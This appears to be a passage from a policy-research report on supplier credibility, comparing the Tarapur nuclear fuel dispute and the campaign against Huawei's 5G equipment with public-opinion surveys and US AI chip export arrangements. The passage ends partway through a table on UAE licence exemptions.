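In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that probably contained American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, and it described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Four years earlier, American officials had told India in writing that they would not accept the use of American material for explosions. None of the Tarapur fuel went into the device. The State Department testified in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) that India had kept its obligations under the 1963 agreement.

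Shipments to Tarapur still slowed. By March 1978, 7.6 tonnes of uranium due the previous September had not left the United States. President Jimmy Carter had told India's parliament in January that the fuel would come, and his officials had recommended a licence. But the decision belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator, and three environmental groups had asked it to hold hearings. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States To Put Off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978), the record of a debate in the lower house, Prime Minister Morarji Desai admitted that Tarapur had cut its output. He insisted that "there is no breach of agreement yet", because the Americans had delayed the fuel without refusing it, and that India would be free to look elsewhere only if they refused. A supplier can therefore do a good deal of harm by delaying, because the buyer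 runs short while still bound by the contract.

That same month Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a two-year grace period, the commission had to reject fuel exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that had not put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. India would accept such safeguards only if the nuclear-armed states accepted them too. The president could override the commission, but Congress could block the override by a vote of both houses.

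Carter released one shipment by executive order in April 1978, according to his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (1978). Zbigniew Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* records that the commission voted unanimously against two more licences in 1980. Carter overrode the commission that June and authorised 39,718 kilograms. He explained in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980) that a refusal might let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement, freeing India to reprocess the fuel it already had.

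Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the Senate that Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. He called India's position blackmail, though India could have replied that the agreement gave it no other means of enforcement. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipments, but the Senate let them through by 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

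One of the two shipments arrived. The Reagan administration then told India that American law prevented it from sending more. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that a 1978 law could not alter a 1963 agreement. In July 1982 the Americans proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the other terms unchanged. By October French negotiators wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, and Rao told parliament that India would not accept this, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). India and France settled the following month, and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

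France also stopped supplying uranium, in 1993. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China and later Russia sold India fuel for the plant.

In this case a statute undid the promise, although Schelling's reasoning suggests that a promise in a statute is more convincing than one from a president. The new terms hurt the side that had already built its plant, much as Vernon would have expected. The Americans wanted to keep control over the spent fuel, which still gave India some bargaining power and probably helped it get a substitute supplier.

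It is harder to tell whether the cut-off alarmed other countries. In 1980 the State Department warned that many would conclude the United States "cannot be counted on as a reliable supplier". But the department was arguing for the shipments at the time, and several European governments had begun building their own enrichment plants before the quarrel.

### Insurance against the next cut-off

India's later negotiating demands are better evidence of what it learned from the episode. Congress cleared the way for a new nuclear deal in 2006, and the two countries concluded a 123 agreement in 2008. India's accompanying agreement with the IAEA, which Rediff published, refers to fuel from companies in several countries and a strategic reserve to last its reactors' lifetime. It also states that India may take "corrective measures" if foreign supply fails, without defining them. The U.S. Congress wrote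 into law that any reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". With decades of fuel in storage, India would have had little to fear from an American cut-off after another nuclear test.

In 2010, the United States and India agreed on terms for reprocessing American-origin nuclear fuel. If the United States suspends its consent for more than six months, the two governments must "enter into consultations on compensation" for lost electricity and broken contracts. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objects that this obliges the United States to discuss compensation but not to pay any. He adds that Japan's arrangements with the United States include an international arbitration tribunal, which India did not get. India evidently valued binding terms, as Schelling would predict, but the United States mostly withheld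 them, which is what Reiter would expect.

The IAEA has tried a different solution, a fuel bank that no single supplier controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million in 2006 if governments would contribute another $100 million, and they did. The bank opened in 2017 at a metal works in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. In late 2019 it received its 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country can buy from the bank at market prices if its supply fails and it cannot get fuel anywhere else. The agency's director general decides whether a country qualifies, so a supplier government has no veto. Kazakhstan is landlocked, however, and the agency had to arrange transit through Russia and China.

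A country can use the nuclear fuel bank only if it has full-scope safeguards in force, so India could not have used such a bank in 1980. The bank protects a country that has accepted every inspection and then has an unrelated dispute with its supplier. No country drew on it in its first five years. Its existence may have discouraged suppliers from cutting off fuel, or the commercial market may have kept countries supplied.

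### The campaign against Huawei

In the 5G dispute, the United States warned its partners against relying on Chinese assurances. According to ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), American policymakers argued from about 2018 that the Chinese government could spy through hidden access points in Huawei's equipment, and they urged other governments to keep the company out. Chinese law requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence work. Huawei replied that it was a private company and not a political actor. Critics in Europe also feared dependence, since a mobile network needs maintenance for years after the purchase.

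Secretary of State Mike Pompeo backed the warning with a threat that the United States might share less intelligence with governments that used Huawei equipment. Chinese diplomats also made threats, and China cut imports from Australia after Australia banned Huawei. No American company was a credible rival to Huawei in this equipment, as Krolikowski and Hall (2023) point out in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*. The main alternatives were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Governments therefore could not easily dismiss the American warning as a sales pitch. They can do so much more easily when the United States warns them about Chinese AI while offering to sell them American AI.

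### Seventy governments on a four-point scale

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie et al., 2023) compares how governments responded in the 70 largest economies other than the United States and China. It scores each government's position as of 15 October 2021 using news reports, usually three or four per country.

| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
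| 1 | Full use, with no apparent restrictions | 18 | Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| 2 | Open approach, with full use likely later | 23 | Brazil, Mexico, South Korea |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or major operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | Germany, Malaysia, Singapore |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, United Kingdom |

They then tested three explanations. If governments respond to the threat they see in China, a country's economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing should matter. If they follow the state that protects them, the relevant factors are alliances with the United States, the number of American troops in the country and the share of its weapons that it buys from American suppliers. The third explanation was trade, which the team measured as imports, exports and total trade with China and with the United States. The team tested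 each explanation with a separate ordered logit model, a regression for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between ranks.

Security ties to the United States predicted the scores most consistently. The model gives these probabilities when one factor varies and the other security ties stay at their averages:

| Country's position | Chance of full use | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
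| No US alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| US alliance | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms from the US | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of arms from the US | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Countries with larger economies or higher military spending were also more likely to restrict Huawei, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Distance from Beijing made no detectable difference. Of the six trade measures, only imports from China had an effect, and countries that relied on them more were friendlier to Huawei.

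The study has some weaknesses. Because the three models are separate, they cannot show whether troops would still matter after controlling for a country's wealth. The published regression table also lists five cut-points between categories. A four-point scale needs three and a six-point scale needs five, so the coefficients may come from a finer scale that the team used as a check. A government's declared position can also differ from what its operators install. Germany scored 3, but Chinese companies supplied 59 percent of the radio equipment in its 5G network.

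The result about troops could mean that governments hosting American soldiers trust American intelligence about Huawei, or that they fear losing the soldiers. If fear is the reason, these governments could accept American conditions on AI chips while doubting that the United States will keep supplying them.

### How three governments avoided saying no

Krolikowski and Hall studied Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany, which all wanted American security and Chinese trade. They describe the three governments' responses as "non-decision decisions", meaning that each moved towards excluding Huawei without making one clear, final choice that Beijing could punish.

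Japan's government announced in December 2018 that it would consider security risks as well as price when buying equipment. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied that it was targeting any company. Partly because the government decided who received radio frequencies, the main mobile operators quickly dropped Huawei, and China hardly reacted.

In early 2020 Britain proposed to limit high-risk suppliers to 35 percent of the network and keep them out of its sensitive core. Then the United States restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. In July British cyber-security officials advised that this made Huawei's products less secure and harder to verify, and the government ordered operators to remove them from 5G networks by 2027. The government could present the ban as a technical result of the American rule, although a rebellion in Parliament was also pushing it toward a ban. The rule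 had also made Huawei a less dependable supplier, regardless of its intentions, and a Chinese AI company that depends on foreign chips is vulnerable in the same way.

Germany tightened its rules on 5G suppliers in stages. A 2021 law let officials judge a supplier's political trustworthiness as well as its components, but did not ban any company by name. Deutsche Telekom had estimated that replacing its Huawei equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion. In 2024 the government and the operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of the 5G network by the end of 2026, with more time for the rest.

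Britain had also tried inspection. From 2010 Huawei funded a centre there to examine its own products, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber-security official reviewed the centre's work. In 2018 the board reported that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. The following year a parliamentary committee found no technical grounds for banning Huawei, but Britain later banned it. Inspectors could look for faults in the equipment but could not test what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do in a crisis.

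### What Europeans wanted

*Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure* (Rühlig and Turcsányi, 2023) reports an online survey of 1,500 people in each of ten EU countries and the United Kingdom, conducted in September and October 2020. Overall, 31.8 percent approved of 5G cooperation with Chinese companies, ranging from 19.4 percent in Sweden to 51.2 percent in Spain. Approval was 41.8 percent for American companies and 66.3 percent for European ones. In Germany, approval was almost the same for American companies (33.3 percent) as for Chinese ones (30.8 percent).

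Opinions about Chinese companies correlated most strongly with trust in China and views of its foreign policy, followed by views of its economic importance. They correlated least with views of its technology and of cyber-security. This suggests that a better security certificate would have changed few people's opinions. But the survey cannot show that distrust caused the opposition, since people who dislike China may answer every question about it unfavourably.

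Public opinion was also a poor guide to policy. Latvians were unusually open to Chinese suppliers, with 44.8 percent in favour, but Latvia's 5G radio network contained no Chinese equipment. Germany's network used mostly Chinese equipment even though Germans were sceptical of it. Operators also had to consider their contracts and existing equipment, and ministers had to consider their countries' allies. The survey took place in the last months of Donald Trump's first term, and Rühlig and Turcsányi expected American companies to have gained support under President Biden.

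### What carries over to AI

The Tarapur agreement failed partly because several American institutions could stop a shipment. The Commerce Department can revoke a licence for AI chips by itself, so a partner faces fewer institutions that could block a shipment but also has fewer officials who might delay a cut-off. The British experience with Huawei applies fairly directly to closed AI models, because a tester can examine the model a company runs today, but the company may replace it next month.

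Nuclear inspectors' clearest advantage over chip inspectors is that uranium is easier to account for. Carter's order gave the amount of uranium to the kilogram, and inspectors could weigh what arrived and follow it through the reactor. Chips are small and numerous. The roughly 760 H100s that would trigger the November 2026 rule fit into 95 servers of eight chips each, and they leave no radioactive traces when moved. An inspector who finds every chip in place still doesn't know who is renting it. Governments argued over whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, but everybody could tell that one had happened, whereas a data centre can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory on the same day with no visible change.

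Uranium is also easier than AI chips to store and to replace with another supplier's. French fuel worked in American-designed reactors, while software written for Nvidia's chips often needs rewriting to run on another maker's. Low-enriched uranium keeps for decades, but stockpiled AI chips would be out of date within a few years. An open-weight model is closer to a fuel reserve, although a stored copy will fall behind newer models.

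Nuclear fuel compares least well with AI in how quickly a cutoff takes effect. More than five years passed between the late shipment of September 1977 and the arrival of French fuel, and Tarapur kept running at reduced power for much of that time. India could complain, threaten and negotiate while its reactors used up the fuel they had. A data centre that loses its supply of new chips also has some time, since the old ones still work. A ministry that uses a closed model over the internet can lose access within hours, so it needs a substitute in place before any dispute starts.

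## Surveys and experiments: whom people trust and which terms they prefer

Europeans' opinions of Chinese 5G suppliers followed their opinions of China more closely than their opinions of its technology. Surveys about AI cover many more countries and show much the same pattern. Some researchers have run experiments that vary the terms of a proposed agreement to find out which ones people care about. A few surveys also include officials and companies.

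### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The widest comparison is *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, which surveyed adults in 25 countries. The median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The median shares who did not trust them were 34, 48 and 60 percent, respectively.

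Trust varied widely by country. At least six in ten people trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, while most European publics distrusted it. Only 13 percent of Americans and 7 percent of Japanese trusted China. But in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, more people trusted China than distrusted it, and half or more also trusted the United States. A government in one of those four countries could probably buy from both the United States and China without much opposition from voters.

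People seem to answer such questions largely based on their general feelings about a country. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 percent. Few Turks have probably compared American and Chinese AI rules, so many of them were presumably judging the two governments as a whole.

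If so, the 2025 figures may already be out of date. By the first half of 2026, people in many countries viewed China more favourably than the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026). The ten-point American lead over China on regulating AI has probably shrunk.

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. People who thought AI benefited society and who supported international cooperation were more trusting of nearly everyone, including the rival. Li suggests that talking about shared benefits might narrow the trust gap. That could be right, but these respondents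 may simply be more trusting in general, which messaging would not change.

Americans' preference for their own government also looks rather weak in other surveys. Pew found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI and 47 percent did not, while 43 percent trusted the EU to do so and 40 percent did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and the highest was 81 percent, in Singapore.

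### Being ahead and being trusted

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about who leads in AI and whose models they trust. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of the countries, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, saw China as the leader. The United States came first only at home and in Japan, India and Vietnam. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, France and the United Kingdom as at least 40 percent, which may mean only that China was the most common answer.

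Public First measured trust as the percentage of respondents who trusted a country's AI models minus the percentage who distrusted them. Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China −8, which put China in tenth place. China trailed the United States by 24 points on trust, even though respondents in most countries thought it was ahead on capability.

A net score doesn't show how many people trust or distrust a country. A score of −8 could come from 20 percent trust and 28 percent distrust, or from 42 percent trust and 50 percent distrust, and a company selling AI models would much prefer the second. The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so it may have more willing customers than one would expect from its score.

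The comparison may also favour the United States slightly. People trusted models from their own country most, and Public First polled in the United States but not in China. If the averages include Americans' ratings of American models, those ratings raised the US score. But with 15 countries polled, even if Americans' net score for their own models was 45 points above everyone else's, it would raise the average by only about 3 points.

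Polls differ on which country Americans think is ahead in AI. In Public First's poll, 51 percent put the United States ahead and 24 percent put China ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, found nearly the reverse, with 36 percent saying China was more advanced and 12 percent saying the United States was. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were unsure. The "about equal" and "unsure" answers cannot explain the difference by themselves, because they should have lowered both countries' shares, and China's share was higher in Pew's survey. Sampling, wording and timing may all have contributed.

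How pollsters ask about trust matters just as much. Only 19 percent of non-Americans told Public First that they did not trust an American model. Yet *8 in 10 Europeans don’t trust US, Chinese firms with data* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that about 84 percent of people in six EU countries did not trust American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 93 percent did not trust Chinese companies to do so. The samples come from different countries, which may explain part of the gap, but people can also find a model's answers reliable and still not want its maker to hold their medical records.

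### How a conjoint experiment works

If a pollster asks people whether AI should be safe, nearly everyone will agree, and the answer won't show what they would give up for it. A conjoint experiment instead asks people to choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed respondents pairs like this one:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
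|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the regulation | government authorities | technology firms |
| Where it applies | national level | international level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, prefer governments to firms or want her own country to decide, and a single choice cannot show which. But the computer draws the features again for each pair, so over thousands of pairs, safety proposals come from governments, and are international, about as often as innovation proposals. If people still choose the safety proposals more often, safety itself must be the reason.

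In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each of 14,239 people in seven countries nine such pairs. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg calculated how often people chose a proposal with each feature. If a feature made no difference, people would choose proposals with it 50 percent of the time.

For all seven countries together, the estimated chance that someone chose a proposal was

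43.7% + 12.5 (if it aimed at safety) − 2.9 (if firms developed it) + 2.9 (if it was international).

The most popular combination was therefore international safety regulation by governments, at about 59 percent, and the least popular was national, innovation-focused regulation by firms, at about 41 percent.

The effect of safety is larger than it looks because, in about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so safety could not affect the choice. When the purposes differed, the results imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time.

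Preferences differed between countries. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of selection. A dagger marks effects that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 † | +10.5 | −4.0 |
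| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 † | +1.6 † | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 † | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 † |

International rules had the least appeal in China and the United States, the two countries a global agreement would most need. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in the other countries preferred international rules, but by only three to seven points. The preference for safety in Germany and Britain was much stronger, so a minister there could probably make an AI agreement with a foreign supplier easier to defend at home by including safety conditions.

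Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation, industry and national flexibility, fits public preferences least well, even among Americans. That could make it harder to persuade countries that buy American chips to adopt American rules too, although a government that badly needs the chips may accept the rules anyway.

About 39 percent of respondents failed an attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The results were nearly the same among those who passed, so inattentive respondents seem to have added noise without pushing the answers in one direction.

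The sample also contained 1,632 people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. Compared with people who had none of these, their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker and their preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ clearly on international rules. Ministers and senior officials are more like this group than like the general public, so national averages may overstate how much negotiators would give up for safety. However, Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, and the group is only a rough proxy for negotiators.

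### Who should lead, and who should enforce

People may want international rules in principle and still reject them if the wrong country writes them. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested this with 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Their proposals varied in four ways:

| Feature | Versions |
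|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the writing | the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | none, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or general risk |

These make 480 possible proposals. Respondents chose between pairs and also rated each proposal separately.

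The number of participating countries mattered most, and people preferred broad participation. In all six countries surveyed, they favoured the UN as leader. They also strongly supported some means of enforcement. The effects were moderate. Gallego and colleagues chart how often people chose proposals with each feature on scales from about 40 to 55 percent, so no feature is likely to have changed that share by much more than 15 percentage points.

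The support for UN leadership is striking because the sample included Americans and Chinese, who could have chosen their own governments. People may expect a leader without AI chips or models to have less reason to apply the rules unfairly. The nuclear fuel bank is based on similar reasoning.

But every proposal in this experiment was international, so a respondent who wanted no global agreement still had to pick one. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose national rules, and the Chinese respondents did. The two results could both be true if Chinese respondents prefer national rules but want the UN in charge of any international ones. A diplomat who read only the experiment by Gallego and colleagues would overestimate Chinese public support for a treaty.

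The preference for enforcement fits Schelling's view that binding promises are worth more than discretionary ones, but it is fairly weak support because respondents gave up nothing by choosing enforcement. A government that accepts global enforcement may have to admit inspectors to its data centres or pay a penalty, and the short label "global enforcement" does not bring those obligations to mind.

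Respondents most often said they worried about weapons and job losses, but proposals to protect user data won more support. Gallego and colleagues found this puzzling and suggest that people may think rules work better for data. If so, respondents were judging whether a proposal would work as well as whether they liked its aim. An agreement on military AI would then have to overcome doubts that inspectors could enforce it, however much people feared the weapons.

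### Whom Americans would put in charge

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Seventy-eight percent answered six or higher, including 48 percent who answered ten.

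Americans were much less sure who should be in charge. Sargent and colleagues asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the substantive options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

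This seems to conflict with Li's finding that Americans trust their own government most. The likely explanation is that a multinational partnership would probably include the United States, so Americans who choose it don't necessarily trust foreigners more than their own government. Li also had people judge each actor, while Sargent and colleagues made them choose one. The wording also matters, because an American might want several governments to oversee an AI system but only one organisation to operate it.

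Sargent and colleagues also found that each extra point of support for monitoring was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above." Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government and 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms, but that concern had no clear association with support for a multinational partnership. Concern about China therefore seems to increase support for American control without much reducing support for cooperation.

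### Officials, companies and the fear of a cut-off

Trust in a government's AI rules is only loosely related to whether buyers expect supply to continue. Some surveys that are not about AI are more relevant to that question. Pew questioned 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, according to News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026). Morning Star's *Survey finds global trust in the US has plummeted* reports that the share of Canadians who considered the United States a reliable partner had fallen from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent, with similar declines in France, Germany and Britain. The interviews took place before the United States suspended two AI models in June.

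Officials are harder to survey, but the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore includes some in its annual poll of Southeast Asian opinion-makers, alongside academics, business people and journalists. In early 2026 it surveyed 2,008 people from all 11 members of ASEAN, the regional association. Asian Pacific Post's *Southeast Asia Tilts Toward China* reports that 65.6 percent trusted Japan, 55.9 percent the EU, 44 percent the United States and 39.8 percent China.

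Trust in the United States had been 47.2 percent a year earlier, according to Bangkok Post's *Survey finds US leadership top geopolitical concern in Asean*. American leadership was the respondents' greatest geopolitical worry. The institute attributed this to "anxiety about inconsistencies in policy and the credibility of long-term commitments", which is very close to a chip buyer's fear of a cut-off or a change of terms. But the institute asked about foreign policy in general, and only some respondents were officials.

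Japan also did well in a survey of German companies by Bitkom, the German digital industry association. According to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*, 72 percent of companies trusted Japan and only 38 percent trusted the United States, down from 51 percent in January. Seventy percent trusted China little or not at all. Japan ranked at or near the top among the public, Southeast Asian opinion-makers and German firms, but most governments are choosing between American and Chinese technology, and trust doesn't help a supplier much if it has little of what buyers need.

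Of the German companies, 49 percent feared losing access to software and platforms, and 57 percent thought they could survive for a year at most without digital imports, according to Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025). The public was more worried. In a survey that the pollsters SWG and Polling Europe presented to members of the European Parliament, 86 percent thought it likely that the United States could restrict Europe's digital services, and 59 percent called this a "real and concrete risk", according to *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (2026).

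The ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, surveyed 5,600 German firms in July 2026, a month after the suspension. Kiara (2026) reports that 88 percent used American cloud services, software or AI and 31 percent depended heavily on them. Only 32 percent considered their dependence very risky, and 42 percent of the firms aware of the risks planned no counter-measures. Those that acted mostly chose cheap measures, such as European or open-source alternatives.

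The ifo institute surveyed firms only after the suspension, and its question differed from Bitkom's, so the two surveys cannot show a change in either direction. The ifo result therefore does not rule out that the suspension alarmed some firms. Testing whether a cut-off worries bystanders would require asking the same firms the same question before and after it.

Doing nothing may also be reasonable for a single firm, because moving its data and software to another provider is expensive. In the earlier hedging example, if the fallback cost twice as much, hedging would be worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off were above 20 percent, rather than 10. A firm whose competitors all use the same American cloud may also expect a cut-off to hurt it no more than it hurts them. The ifo researchers want Europe to invest jointly in computing power and energy, since the choices of individual firms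 will not remove the shared risk.

### Whether opinions survive a price

In an EU survey released in June 2026, 82 percent of respondents wanted less dependence on technology from outside the EU (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*). In a YouGov poll, almost two-thirds of Europeans thought replacing American services with European ones was a good idea, but respondents were divided on whether it was realistic (Scott 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*).

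People's behavior differs even more from their stated views. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, yet most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. They may have found nothing better, or their distrust may have been too mild to matter for everyday tasks. Either way, a supplier can keep customers who distrust it if its product is good and the alternatives are worse.

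Both conjoint experiments left out price and several of the terms that matter most in an export deal, such as how much notice the supplier must give before revoking a licence and whether it pays compensation. Researchers could easily add these. For example, respondents could choose between American chips at the market price with no guarantee and the same chips for 10 percent more with compensation for any cut-off.

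An experiment like that would show how much more people would pay for a more credible promise. Suppose the guarantee raised the chance that respondents chose a deal by 10 percentage points, and each 10 percent increase in price lowered it by 5. On average, respondents would then accept a price about 20 percent higher to get the guarantee. A figure near zero would count against the prediction that partners value binding terms.

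Procurement officials and ministers' advisers would be the most useful respondents, because they know what a delayed shipment costs. But they are few, and they would have a reason not to answer candidly. If an official admitted that her government would pay 20 percent more for a guarantee, the supplier would learn that it could charge that much.

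## What the agreements say: promises, conditions and discretion

Partners can pay for a guarantee only if a supplier offers one, and the American arrangements announced since January 2025 seldom include one. They do include many other promises about chip quantities, investment and security, some much more precise than others. It helps to compare the arrangements by who promises what, for how long and on what conditions, who checks compliance, and what the partner can do if the supplier withdraws.

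### The diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published five days before leaving office, was the most precise of them. It sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier included the United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and could expect to be refused chips. Most of the world was in the second tier.

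Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, until the end of 2027. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards it. A government that aligned its security and export rules with Washington's could double its quota, and a company that met a published set of security requirements could apply for a much larger allowance of its own. American cloud companies could build there too, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

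A minister in Warsaw or New Delhi could therefore look up what the country would get and what it would have to do to get more. But Washington had written the rule alone, and R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes a "significant diplomatic backlash" from allies placed in the second tier. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in that tier, even though the EU is a single market, and the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The R Street essay also blames poorly communicated export controls for efforts in several countries to replace American technology with local products. That may be partly right, but American trade disputes with the same countries were also growing at the time, and nobody has separated the two effects.

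BIS dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, but the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries and companies. An exporter sending a large order to Poland was relying on a press release and a guidance note, because the regulation still required a licence.

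The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres. It has no country quotas and gives officials much more discretion. The commerce secretary can add any country to the five that now need licences, after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. A government can't measure how close it is to tolerating evasion the way it could count the chips left in a quota.

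### The United Arab Emirates

In the week that BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced the first of the deals that replaced it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

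The Emirati promises were more concrete. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The Emirati company G42 would build the Abu Dhabi campus, but the U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus's computing power was for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments would cooperate on checking customers' identities. Reuters' sources mentioned up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but neither government confirmed the number.

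The two governments haven't published the framework agreement either. That July, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described the arrangement as "trust-but-verify" and said an inspector could simply count the racks (The National, 2025). UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens ‘Ironclad’ Partnership* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting of officials from both countries, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the framework a "gold standard". Outsiders, including other governments deciding what to ask for, can't check these descriptions against the agreement's text.

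The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register is much better evidence because it is a public legal text. American regulations place countries in lettered groups according to how far the United States trusts them with sensitive goods. BIS removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) notes that the UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their controls.

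The new status did not by itself free the UAE from chip licences, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains to the law firm's clients. A shipment escapes the licence requirement only if the recipient and every end user are on a list that BIS keeps:

| On the list | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | State-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
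| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No end date |
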